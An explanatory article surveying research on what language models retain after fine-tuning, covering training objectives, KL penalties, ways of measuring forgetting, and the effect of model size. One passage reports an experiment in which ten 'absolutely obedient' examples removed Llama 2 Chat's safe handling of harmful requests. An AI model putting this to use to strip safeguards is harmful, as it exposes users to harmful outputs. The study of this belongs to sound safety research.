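# What Decides Whether a Language Model Keeps Its Capabilities After Fine-Tuning: Model Size, Training Intensity, KL Penalty, Dataset Diversity and Objective Type

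## Fine-tuning and the five factors said to decide what survives it

Fine-tuning is the further training of a neural network that has already been through a long first round of training, called pretraining in the case of a language model. Developers begin pretraining with random weights, which are the adjustable numbers, often billions of them, that determine the network's output. They adjust the weights over an enormous body of text until the network predicts each next token (a word or a fragment of one) well. The pretrained model can draw on a great deal of grammar, fact, code and arithmetic, but it continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning then trains the model on far less data of a more particular kind, such as conversations, legal exam questions or calls to software tools.

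A language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so training that improves one ability can damage others. Fine-tuning a model on chemistry may improve its chemistry but make it worse at programming, even though the new data contain no programs. How much the model retains varies a lot between runs. Practitioners usually attribute this variation to five factors: the size of the model, how hard they train it, whether a penalty keeps it close to its starting point, how varied the training data are, and whether the objective is imitation, preference training or reinforcement learning.

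The starting model is the model just before the fine-tuning under discussion, whether it is raw from pretraining or can already follow instructions. The target task is the new task. Prior capabilities are what the starting model could already do, which in practice means what benchmarks unrelated to the target task can sample. Retention is how much of that remains in measured performance after fine-tuning, and forgetting is how much is lost. Both definitions refer to measured performance because, as Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, a new wrong answer may mean only that the test no longer draws out knowledge the model still has.

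Most of the interest in what survives fine-tuning comes from developers who update models, because pretraining again from scratch costs too much. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) says that fine-tuning can damage robustness, reasoning and safety behaviour as well as test scores. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) checks nine categories of ability after fine-tuning, including two safety tests, which cover resistance to jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's refusals) and refusal of plainly harmful requests. If a developer adds tool use to a chat model and the model loses its refusals, the product is worse even if it scores well on tool use.

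A smaller group trains models to remove an ability instead, such as the ability to help someone make a weapon. Anything that protects prior capabilities makes this harder, and the training counts as a failure if the ability is only hidden.

### Three objectives and a shortcut

Pretraining adjusts a model's weights to reduce a number called the loss. At each position in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then takes a small step that way. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

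Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps this loss and changes the data. The developer supplies prompts with example answers, written by people or by another model, and trains the model to reproduce the answers token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, y^*_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y* is the example answer, and π with the subscript θ is the model with its current weights. Developers leave the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model learns to produce answers rather than predict questions (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The loss does not depend on what the model would have written without the example. If the example ends "The answer is 12" and the model would have ended "x = 12", training still pushes the model towards the example's wording, although both are right.

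In reinforcement learning (RL) the model writes its own answers, and training then makes the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, write the basic policy-gradient loss ("policy" being the RL word for the model) in a form that sits neatly beside the SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RL}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi}\left[A(x,y)\,\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

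The symbol 𝔼 stands for the average over prompts x from the dataset D and answers y that the model produces. A is the advantage, which measures how good an answer was compared with other answers to the same prompt. It is calculated from rewards, which may come from an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right, or from a second model trained on human preferences. If the model writes four answers to a maths problem and only the first is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their average is 0.25. Subtracting that average gives the correct answer an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. GRPO, the RL algorithm used in most of the studies of forgetting, calculates advantages this way and usually also divides them by the spread of the group's rewards.

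Unlike the SFT loss, this loss uses answers sampled from the model itself and gives some of them a negative weight, which makes them less likely. Researchers call data on-policy if they are sampled from the model in its current state of training, and off-policy if they come from another source or an older version of the model. Lambert notes that work on preference training often uses "on-policy" more loosely, to include answers that the starting model produced before training began.

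If all four answers are wrong during RL, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. This is one reason developers normally run SFT first. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) describes SFT as a necessary warm-up, without which RL may lack a reliable training signal.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. It needs no separate reward model, and in its basic form the model writes nothing during training. The loss compares the model in training with a frozen copy of the starting model. For a single pair, let g with the subscript c be the amount by which the log-probability of the chosen answer has risen above its value in the frozen copy, and g with the subscript r the same amount for the rejected answer. Then:

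$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_c - g_r)\big)$$

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the chosen answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the frozen copy of the starting model. The constant β sets how strongly the new model is kept close to that copy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers, so it can fall even while both become less likely.

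Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits which numbers training can change, and it works with any of the three objectives. The developer freezes the model's weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen one, and trains only the thin matrices. A square matrix 4,096 numbers wide has about 16.8 million entries. With thin matrices of width 16, LoRA trains about 131,000 numbers instead, less than one per cent as many. Developers use LoRA mainly because it saves memory. Many people also expect a model trained this way to forget less, but only experiments can settle whether it does.

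In practice, developers chain these methods. Lambert describes the recipe for Tülu 3, an openly documented family of models from the research institute Ai2, as SFT on roughly a million example answers, then training on roughly a million preference pairs, then RL on about 10,000 prompts. Each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. A study of forgetting under RL that starts from a model already trained with SFT therefore measures something different from one that starts from a raw pretrained model, even if both use the same algorithm and benchmarks.

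### KL divergence

To talk about how far fine-tuning has moved a model, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

It equals zero when the two are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

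If a prompt has only two possible answers, the starting model might give each a probability of 0.5, and the fine-tuned model might give them 0.9 and 0.1. With the starting model as P, the KL divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80 = 0.51 nats. With the fine-tuned model as P, it is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats. Both calculations compare the same two models, but the results differ because each weights the disagreements by the probabilities of whichever model is P.

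The gap gets much wider if fine-tuning continues to probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01. The first figure then rises to 1.61 nats and the second only to 0.64. The first figure grows without limit as the second answer's probability approaches zero, while the second figure can never pass 0.69 in this example. So the direction that averages over the starting model's answers rises sharply when the new model stops giving answers the starting model gave. The other direction, which RL practitioners call reverse KL, rises sharply when the new model gives answers the starting model almost never gave.

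A language model has far too many possible answers to add up. Researchers sample some and average the difference between the two models' log-probabilities.

A KL penalty adds this quantity to the training objective. In RL, it usually does so by subtracting β times the reverse KL from the reward. Suppose the first answer in the example above receives a reward of 1 and the second receives 0. Raising the first answer's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 then increases the average reward by 0.4. With β at 1, the penalty is 0.37, which leaves a net gain of only 0.03. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.037, the net gain is about 0.36, and raising the probability further would still improve the objective.

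Studies differ in the direction of KL they use and the text they compute it on, so 0.5 nats in one paper may not be comparable to 0.5 nats in another. Shenfeld and colleagues took the starting model as P and measured KL on prompts from the target task. Marek and colleagues used the same direction but applied their penalty on text resembling the old training data.

### Catastrophic forgetting

The problem is older than language models. In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 single-digit sums that involve a one, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9. Once it got them all right, they trained it on the 17 sums that involve a two. According to *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the decade that followed, accuracy on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within one to five rounds of training on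 the new ones. Five rounds later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round the network got none of the old sums right. Roger Ratcliff soon reported similar losses in other networks. This abrupt loss of earlier learning when a network learns something new became known as catastrophic interference, or catastrophic forgetting.

People also lose old associations when they learn conflicting new ones, but in the classic experiments they lost them gradually. French traced this difference between people and networks to the network's single set of shared weights. Sharing weights lets a network generalise to examples it has not seen, but it also means that training on the twos changes the weights that encode the ones, and nothing in that training restores them.

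His review also reports that, in domains with a lot of internal regularity, researchers found that a network first trained on a random sample of the domain stopped forgetting catastrophically, because new examples mostly resembled what it had already learned. Language is a very regular domain, and pretraining covers a huge sample of it. On that reasoning, a large pretrained model should be fairly safe from catastrophic forgetting.

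Fine-tuning has caused severe forgetting in some studies and much less in others. Marek and colleagues trained a small language model of two million weights on four tasks in turn: adding three-digit numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits, and adding modulo 1,000. With ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed much as it had in 1989, though this model had no broad pretraining to help preserve it. Harmon and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of full-sized models, which reported losses of about 2% in one case and about 10% in another on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many school and university subjects. They then examined nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods in common use and found mostly low to moderate forgetting, although the research topic is still called "catastrophic forgetting".

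### The five claims

Stated baldly, these are the common beliefs about what decides the outcome:

1. Larger models forget less than smaller ones.
2. Harder training, with a higher learning rate, more steps or more trainable weights, causes more forgetting.
3. A KL penalty protects prior capabilities.
4. Varied training data protect prior capabilities better than narrow data.
5. RL causes less forgetting than SFT.

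All five factors need testing. *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that forgetting under standard LoRA fine-tuning seemed to get worse as models grew. The claim about RL is disputed, since Joshi and colleagues attribute much of SFT's bad reputation to badly chosen learning rates.

The factors are hard to test separately because changing one usually also changes how far the model ends up from where it started, and that distance may be what drives the forgetting. A KL penalty acts on the distance directly, but other factors can change it too. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) gives a small example in which raising the learning rate of an SFT run made the KL from the starting model climb more steeply, to a level that the run with the lower rate would eventually have reached with more steps.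 Safety scores fell slightly and helpfulness fell considerably, but it is hard to tell whether the learning rate or the distance caused the drops. Switching from SFT to RL raises the same difficulty, because Shenfeld and colleagues found that their RL runs moved less in KL for the same gain on the target task.

Researchers disagree about why forgetting happens. One explanation is limited capacity: a network with a fixed number of weights can hold only so much, so once it is full it must lose something to learn anything new. The other is optimisation, meaning that training changes the weights in ways that do more damage than the new task requires. If capacity is the limit, a KL penalty or a low learning rate can only set how much of the old is given up for how much of the new, whereas if optimisation is at fault, the same measures could save nearly everything with little loss on the target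 task. Marek and colleagues found signs of both, with the balance depending on how full the model was before fine-tuning.

Any comparison of retention also has to account for how much the model learned, because a method can appear to protect capabilities just by barely teaching the target task. A learning rate of zero, for example, gives perfect retention because it leaves the model unchanged.

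## How retention is measured, and when a lost capability is only hidden

Retention is harder to measure than improvement on the target task, which usually comes with its own test. Researchers have to choose which tests to run and how to compare the model before and after fine-tuning, and each choice affects how much forgetting they find.

### Average scores

Most studies run the starting model and the fine-tuned model on the same benchmarks and report the fall in the average score. Joshi and colleagues, for example, take the plain mean over their nine categories. An average lets gains pay for losses. If a model gains ten points in maths and loses ten in coding, with three other benchmarks unchanged, the average does not move at all. *InstructReplay* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned on new facts, sets every gain to zero before averaging over its five benchmarks:

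$$F_{\text{clipped}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k} \max\left(0,\; G_k^{0} - G_k\right)$$

Here G with the superscript 0 is the starting model's score on benchmark k, and G without it is the fine-tuned model's. By this formula, the model that lost coding ability and gained maths ability shows two points of forgetting. The study also reports the largest single drop, which would be ten. Small changes to a model move its scores slightly up or down, and because of clipping, the formula counts the drops but ignores the gains. A model that is no worse on average will therefore still appear to have forgotten something.

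Measured forgetting also depends on the baseline. *Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2025) trains models on several language tasks in turn and measures forgetting as the drop from the best accuracy a model reached on a task at any stage. If accuracy on one task starts at 60%, rises to 75% and ends at 68%, this counts as seven points of forgetting, even though the model finishes eight points above where it started.

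Researchers also differ on whether to report forgetting in percentage points or as a percentage of the original score, and *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) defines it both ways. Falls from 80% to 70% and from 20% to 10% are both ten points, but the first is a loss of 12.5% of the original score and the second is a loss of 50%.

### Loss on old text, and agreement with the starting model

Benchmarks cover only the abilities somebody thought to test. An alternative is to measure how much worse the model has become at predicting the kind of text it saw in pretraining. Marek and colleagues think of forgetting as this drift on the pretraining distribution. For models fine-tuned on Python code or on mathematical web pages, *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) reports loss on a sample of the Pile, a large public collection of text.

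The loss measures changes in probability that are too small to flip a benchmark answer, and it doesn't require extracting an answer from the output. But it shows little about what the model has lost. A rise of 0.05 nats per token could come from slightly worse predictions everywhere, or from a rise of 5 nats on one token in a hundred, and those tokens might be all the chemistry in the test text.

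In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) raised other objections to this kind of measure. If the starting model predicts a text badly, it has little to forget, and the loss will hardly change. Improvement on one part of the text can hide damage to another. And if the starting model gives the true next token a low probability, fine-tuning can change which token the model ranks first while barely changing the probability of the true one.

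Kalajdzievski proposed measuring retention with the usual next-token loss, using the starting model's predictions as the targets. The result is closely related to KL divergence, but it stays above zero even for an unchanged model, because a model does not give its own predictions a probability of 1.

His example from 2024 shows why this might matter. He fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat, a small chat model from Meta, on 6,400 examples from OpenOrca, a collection of instructions with answers by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. He then tested it on the harder questions in the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a multiple-choice science exam. Accuracy fell only from 54.1% to 52.0%, but the fine-tuned model gave the same answer as the starting model on just 67.2% of the questions.

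Some of the changed answers may have been wrong both times, so Kalajdzievski goes too far in concluding that the two models succeed or fail on a different 32.8% of the questions. Accuracy fell by 2.1 points, so the questions that went from right to wrong outnumber those that went from wrong to right by 2.1% of the test. Together, these two groups make up at most 32.8% of the test, so between 2.1% and about 17.5% of the questions went from right to wrong. Agreement alone cannot narrow that range, because it counts every changed answer the same way, including improvements. The scaling law that Kalajdzievski built on this measure has the same limitation.

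### Counting the questions that change

Separating losses from gains requires looking at individual questions. Harmon and colleagues record whether each answer was right before and after training. They define forgetting as the share of all questions that went from right to wrong, and "backward transfer" as the share that went from wrong to right.

One of their comparisons is between the pretrained version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and the version trained to follow instructions. After a correction for guessing, 8.0% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.9% from wrong to right, so an average would show a slight improvement. In their knowledge category, however, 23.4% went from right to wrong and only 5.1% from wrong to right. In maths problems that require a written answer, 2.8% went from right to wrong and 21.6% from wrong to right.

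The correction is necessary because a lucky guess before fine-tuning and an unlucky one afterwards look just like forgetting. Two coin-flippers answering yes-or-no questions would show 25% forgetting with nothing to forget. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or picks at random among the k options. A fraction (k − 1)/k of its guesses will then be wrong, so a model with accuracy a must have guessed correctly on a share x of all the questions:

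$$x = \frac{1-a}{k-1}$$

With 80% accuracy on four-option questions, x is 6.7%. Multiplying x by the fine-tuned model's error rate gives an estimate of how many answers would go from right to wrong by luck. They subtract this from the raw count F:

$$F_{\text{true}} = \max\left(F - \frac{1-a_{\text{pre}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{post}}),\; 0\right)$$

Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and no question goes from wrong to right. The raw count is 10%, the correction is 6.7% × 30% = 2%, and the adjusted figure is 8%. (The paper gives "about 6%" for a fall of this size, but its own formula gives 8%.)

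The correction can be too small because it treats the fine-tuned model's errors as independent of the starting model's guesses. The questions a model guesses on before fine-tuning are probably much the same ones it guesses on afterwards. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on four-option questions guesses on 26.7% of them. If it runs the test twice with unchanged weights and guesses afresh each time, it will get 5% of all questions right the first time and wrong the second. The correction removes only 1.3 percentage points, so the unchanged model appears to have forgotten 3.7% of the questions.

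The error in practice may be smaller. Harmon and colleagues suspect that RL training barely changed INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, yet it still showed 1.3% forgetting and 1.4% backward transfer. When they counted only questions on which a model's results agreed across random seeds, the overall trends stayed the same. Still, a difference of one or two percentage points between two training methods is weak evidence that one causes less forgetting.

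### CapTrack: losses other than wrong answers

A fine-tuned model can keep its accuracy and still become worse to use. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, a framework from March 2026, therefore define forgetting as any systematic drift that harms a model's capabilities, its default behaviour or the reliability with which it carries out instructions. They sort what they test into three groups:

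| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do when prompted well | Knowledge, reasoning, faithfulness to sources, coping with rephrased questions and other languages |
| WILL | What the model does by default | Answering or refusing, how much ground an answer covers, length, formatting |
| HOW | How reliably the model carries out a request | Following instructions, keeping to an output format, calling tools, remembering earlier turns, citing sources |

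The suite adapts 28 existing benchmarks, cut down to about 19,300 test items. One set of school maths problems is used in all three groups, to test whether the answer is right (CAN), whether the model answers at all (WILL), and whether a program can parse the output (HOW). A language model acts as judge for 14 of the 52 metrics. Thede and colleagues compared ten judges and found that the measured changes typically varied by only about one percentage point between them.

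Their opening example is a Qwen3 model with 80 billion weights, fine-tuned on legal data. Its score rose by 0.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, and by 0.7% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as a word limit. A developer who ran only those two tests would miss that the model's multilingual robustness had fallen by 16.4% and that its answers had become 4.3% less verbose. These are relative changes, so a fall of 16.4% would take a score of 70 to about 58.5.

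A law firm might prefer shorter answers, so not everyone would call them a loss. Thede and colleagues accept that some of the drift they measure is a trade-off that depends on the application. The CAN group, by contrast, is meant to capture what a model can do under ideal prompting, but every score in it depends on the specific prompt and marking method used. A model can therefore score low on an ability it still has.

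### When the form of the answer causes the loss

Harmon and colleagues tested raw pretrained models, and versions trained further on code, with the same chat-style prompt they used for instruction-tuned models. The coding models appeared to have forgotten a great deal. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that a coding model might answer a question about the US president and then continue with a block of code. Some models stored the correct answer in a variable and printed it, where the marking script could not find it. The coding models showed much less forgetting when the prompt included a few worked examples of the format.

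Replacing the marking script with a language model that picked out the final answer shrank the measured losses of the worst outlier, a maths model, but did not change the overall trends. Marking errors therefore explain some of the extreme results but not the general pattern.

Joshi and colleagues found that most of the drop in scores came from tests that require the model to write an answer. At the highest learning rate they tried, scores on those tests fell by about 20 to 49 points, depending on the target task and training method, while scores on tests with fixed answer options fell by only 3 to 8 points. In one run on tool use, the IFEval score fell from 73.3% to 40.1%, while the MMLU score fell from 71.8% to 70.5%.

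These results don't show whether the model lost knowledge or only the ability to express it, because the two test formats covered different abilities. The written tests covered instruction following, code, maths and safety, while the fixed-option tests covered knowledge and common sense. A long answer also gives the model more chances to make a mistake. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time. Joshi and colleagues suggest testing the same abilities in multiple-choice form, which would help to separate lost knowledge from trouble producing an answer.

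The opposite can also happen, with written answers appearing to improve while accuracy falls. *The Resolution Blind Spot* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained with several rounds of SFT on short passages of textbook prose. A score based on character overlap with reference answers rose from 0.292 to 0.506, and a language-model judge preferred a later version to an earlier one in 69% of comparisons. But accuracy on multiple-choice questions in the same field fell 2.4 to 3.8 points from 70.9% in every run in the chain longer than one epoch (a single pass through the data). One version lost 4.1 points on machine learning, the subject with the most training examples. The answers had come to resemble the textbook more closely, which raised the overlap score and made the judge more likely to prefer them.

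### Erased or hidden?

A hidden ability may be easy to restore, which helps a developer who lost it by accident but is a problem for one who meant to remove it.

Fine-tuning might hide an ability by changing which task the model infers from a prompt. The model must infer from the prompt alone whether to translate a sentence, continue it or answer it. According to Harmon and colleagues' summary, *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference* (Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan, 2024) found that fine-tuning skews this inference but leaves the capabilities in place. For example, a hypothetical model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative might start labelling reviews that the user wanted it to summarise.

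If this is what happened, a different prompt should bring the ability back. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha's paper as evidence that it can. Recovery by prompting is about the best evidence that an ability was only hidden. Prompting doesn't change the weights, so unless the prompt gave the answer away, the ability must have been there all along.

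In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) looked for the old ability inside small models. They built some with Tracr, a tool that compiles a program into a network's weights, and trained others on strings from an artificial grammar. One task was counting. Suppose a model can count the *a*s in a string, and the researchers fine-tune it to count *b*s instead. If every training string has three more *b*s than *a*s, the model can get them all right by counting *a*s as before and adding three.

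Jain and colleagues call such an addition a wrapper. They found that removing a few weights or neurons often removed the wrapper, and the model then performed its old task again. They could also recover the old answers with a simple linear readout of the network's internal activity. When they fine-tuned models again on some of the pretraining data, the old ability came back within a few steps. They saw a similar recovery in models trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories.

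These experiments cover fairly gentle fine-tuning, at learning rates often ten to a thousand times lower than in pretraining, and the wrapper result applies to cases where the old ability is useful for the new task. Some developers fine-tune at higher learning rates, or for tasks where the old ability isn't useful.

Retraining is weaker evidence than prompting that an ability was only hidden, because retraining might teach it again from scratch. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) designed an experiment that mostly rules out this possibility. They pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and fine-tuned it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%.

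To test whether the model had lost the facts, Zheng and colleagues retrained saved copies from throughout the run on half of the old questions for one epoch, then tested each copy on the other half. The retraining questions did not contain the answers to the test questions, so a model that had lost those facts would have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps recovered to nearly 100%, and the copy from the end of the run recovered to 96%. Nearly all the facts were therefore still in the weights, but the model had lost the ability to apply its knowledge to the old questions, which the paper calls task alignment.

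Their safety experiment is weaker evidence that a lost capability was only hidden. They trained Llama 2 7B Chat for ten epochs on ten examples that recast it as an absolutely obedient assistant, and the share of harmful requests it handled safely fell from 100% to 0%. Training on ten examples of refusals then raised that share to about 99%. But refusing is a simple behaviour, and ten examples might be enough to teach it to a model that had never refused anything. A convincing test would train a model with no safety training on the same ten refusals and compare its score.

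### Forgetting that reverses itself

Palit and colleagues found that a model can recover old facts without retraining on old data. They pretrained a model on two sets of invented biographies, A and B, and then fine-tuned it on new people whose details overlapped with B's but not with A's. Recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, then partly returned as it learned them. After that, recall of A declined slowly and kept declining. When the new details overlapped with both A and B, recall declined slowly but did not collapse.

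They reproduced this in a much simpler network that represents each fact i by a vector, its key:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector μ is common to all facts, e is particular to one fact, and α sets how much the facts share. Let h with the subscript a be the network's internal state for an old fact a. During fine-tuning on new facts, it moves approximately like this:

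$$\frac{dh_a}{dt} = -\alpha\,\bar{\delta}_B$$

Here δ̄ is the average error signal from the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all the old facts move in the same direction at the same speed. That shift favours the answers that occur in the new data, and the network can no longer retrieve the facts in A. But the old facts have hardly moved relative to one another, so the information that distinguishes them survives.

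The recovery depends on normalisation, a step in the network that rescales each internal state to a fixed length. A large shift shared across facts therefore shrinks the part of the state that is specific to each fact. Early in training this does not harm the new facts, because their specific parts still point to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the new facts, the shift weakens the parts that point to the right answers, so training reduces it and the old facts become retrievable again. Each old fact has also been drifting in its own direction, and these separate drifts together cause the lasting loss.

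Two interventions support this account. In a model trained on the synthetic biographies, subtracting the common shift removed the collapse. In an ordinary pretrained language model, removing a single direction from each weight update restored old facts. Without that intervention, old facts returned in the pretrained model only when the subjects of the new facts gave no clue to the answers, so developers can't rely on further training to undo the damage.

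*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) also separates a fast process from a slow one. In its account, a model's outputs adapt quickly to narrow training data, while noise from the weight updates slowly degrades its underlying representations. Between those two stages, the model seems to have forgotten things that researchers can still recover. The analysis covers SFT on data narrower than the original training data and leaves RL for later work. If it holds more widely, an apparent loss of capability could be mostly recoverable after a short run but mostly real after a very long one.

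Restoring a capability does not always show that the fine-tuned model still had it. *HyperRepair* (2026) recovers general abilities by attaching a small extra network to the frozen fine-tuned weights, but that network could be supplying abilities that the fine-tuned weights have lost.

### How the measure can change the conclusion

Two careful studies of the same factor can disagree simply because they measure forgetting differently. In Joshi and colleagues' tool-use run, for example, the model trained at a high learning rate lost about one point on MMLU and 33 points on IFEval.

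Whether a larger model appears to forget more can also depend on how the loss is measured. Harmon and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models before and after extensive further training on code. Before that training, the 3-billion-weight model could solve 8.4% of a set of maths problems with written answers, and the 32-billion-weight model could solve 18.7%. The smaller model lost 4.6% of all the problems and the larger one lost 10.0%. The larger model therefore lost about twice as many problems, but both lost a little over half of those they could solve before.

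Papers also use inconsistent labels for how much a model forgets. Harmon and colleagues call forgetting "low" if it affects less than 10% of the questions, while Thede and colleagues call a relative fall in accuracy of between 10% and 20% "major". If a model's accuracy drops from 80% to 71% without it answering any new questions correctly, both labels apply, because it has forgotten 9% of the questions and its accuracy has fallen by about 11% in relative terms.

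When a model is tested can matter as much as which test is used. In Palit and colleagues' experiment, a researcher would conclude that more training reduces forgetting if they compared the bottom of the collapse with a somewhat later point, but that it increases forgetting if they compared the peak of the recovery with the end of the run.

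## Model size

Many developers expect a large model to forget less than a small one because it has more room to store new learning alongside what it already knows. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that current language models can store 2 to 4 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 6 million weights can hold about 1.5 to 3 megabytes, and a model with 8 billion can hold about 2 to 4 gigabytes.

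How much of its capacity a model has used depends on both its size and the amount of text it was trained on, so researchers use tokens per parameter as a rough gauge. Developers who want the lowest loss for a fixed amount of pretraining computation use about 7 to 20 tokens per parameter. Others choose a smaller model, which takes less computation to run, and train it for much longer, in extreme cases on 60,000 tokens per parameter. Models of different sizes trained on the same text therefore also differ in how much of their capacity they have used. Three trillion tokens is 3,000 per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters, but only about 430 for one with 7 billion.

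### Two early studies that disagreed

Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, worked mostly with image classifiers. They pretrained networks on about 14 million labelled images, then fine-tuned them to tell apart first airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, and then dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A 5.7-million-weight vision transformer (an image model with an architecture like a language model's) lost about 6.5 points of accuracy on the first group while it learned the second, and one with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a point.

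Ramasesh and colleagues trained each network at several learning rates and tested it on both the old and new groups throughout. They then compared the best accuracy each network could reach on the new group for any given accuracy on the old one. Larger pretrained networks generally did better, among both vision transformers and ResNets (an older type of image network), so their better retention wasn't a result of learning less.

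Spare capacity can't fully explain the benefit of size, because a large untrained network has as much of it as a large pretrained one, yet ResNets trained from random weights got no clear benefit from being larger. Ramasesh and colleagues suggest that large pretrained networks keep different classes further apart internally. They measured the overlap between the internal representations of classes from the two groups, where zero means the representations are perpendicular. For a ResNet with 42.5 million weights, the average overlap was 0.907 without pretraining and 0.466 with it. Among pretrained networks, the overlap fell as size increased. If a network represents dogs and cats in nearly perpendicular directions, an update that improves its recognition of dogs will hardly affect its recognition of cats.

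In a smaller experiment, Ramasesh and colleagues fine-tuned language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, first on film reviews for 1,500 steps and then on Wikipedia for 10,000. The best combined accuracy on the two kinds of text rose with model size.

All these tests measured how well networks retained tasks learned in fine-tuning. Networks forgot more of what they had learned in pretraining. When vision transformers were fine-tuned on photographs of house numbers, size protected their accuracy on the original pretraining task a good deal. The largest one's accuracy fell from 47.7% to 30.2%, while the smallest one's fell from 27.2% to 0.9%. Size did almost nothing for the ResNets in this test, and even the largest, with 62.6 million weights, fell from 44.6% to 0.3%.

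A year later, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) reported the opposite for language models in *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*. They trained four sizes of BLOOMZ, a multilingual instruction-tuned model, on five writing tasks in turn, such as simplifying a text and writing a headline. They measured forgetting as the relative fall in score, averaged over the five stages. On MMLU, forgetting rose with size, from 9.5% at 1.1 billion weights to 10.7% at 1.7 billion, 14.6% at 3 billion and 18.4% at 7.1 billion.

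MMLU questions have four options, however, so a model that knows nothing will score about 25%. The smallest BLOOMZ model started at 27.2% and had almost nothing to lose. The last column of this table shows how much of the reading score above chance each model lost, since the reading test also has four options per question:

| BLOOMZ size | MMLU, before → after | Reading comprehension, before → after | Share of above-chance reading score lost |
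|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 27.2% → 23.8% | 36.8% → 27.3% | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 28.7% → 24.5% | 42.7% → 30.1% | 71% |
| 3 billion | 30.0% → 24.3% | 48.3% → 31.4% | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 33.1% → 25.6% | 48.8% → 33.1% | 66% |

On MMLU, all four models ended within about 1.2 points of chance. The larger ones fell further mainly because they had started higher, a possible explanation that Luo and colleagues also give. The reading test allows a fairer comparison because every model stayed above chance, and there the largest model lost the smallest share of its above-chance score. Luo and colleagues also ran six reasoning tests, on which guessing would score about 37% on average. From the smallest model to the largest, the losses in above-chance score on these tests were about 50%, 29%, 47% and 44%, which shows no trend with size.

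The floor doesn't explain everything in the study. Luo and colleagues also trained two sizes of mT0, a model with a different architecture. After the correction for the floor, the version with 1.2 billion weights lost about 55% of its reading score and the version with 3.7 billion lost about 66%. On the reasoning tests, they lost about 59% and 86%, respectively. The larger model lost more on both, but two models are too few to establish a trend.

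Results from reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward comes from a model of human preferences, were closer to those of Ramasesh and colleagues. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained models with up to 52 billion weights. Their small models got worse on many standard language tests, which they called an alignment tax. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion weights improved when the prompt contained no worked examples, and did about as well as before when it contained some. A floor effect can't explain this pattern, because it would make the small models appear to lose less.

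### A formula for forgetting

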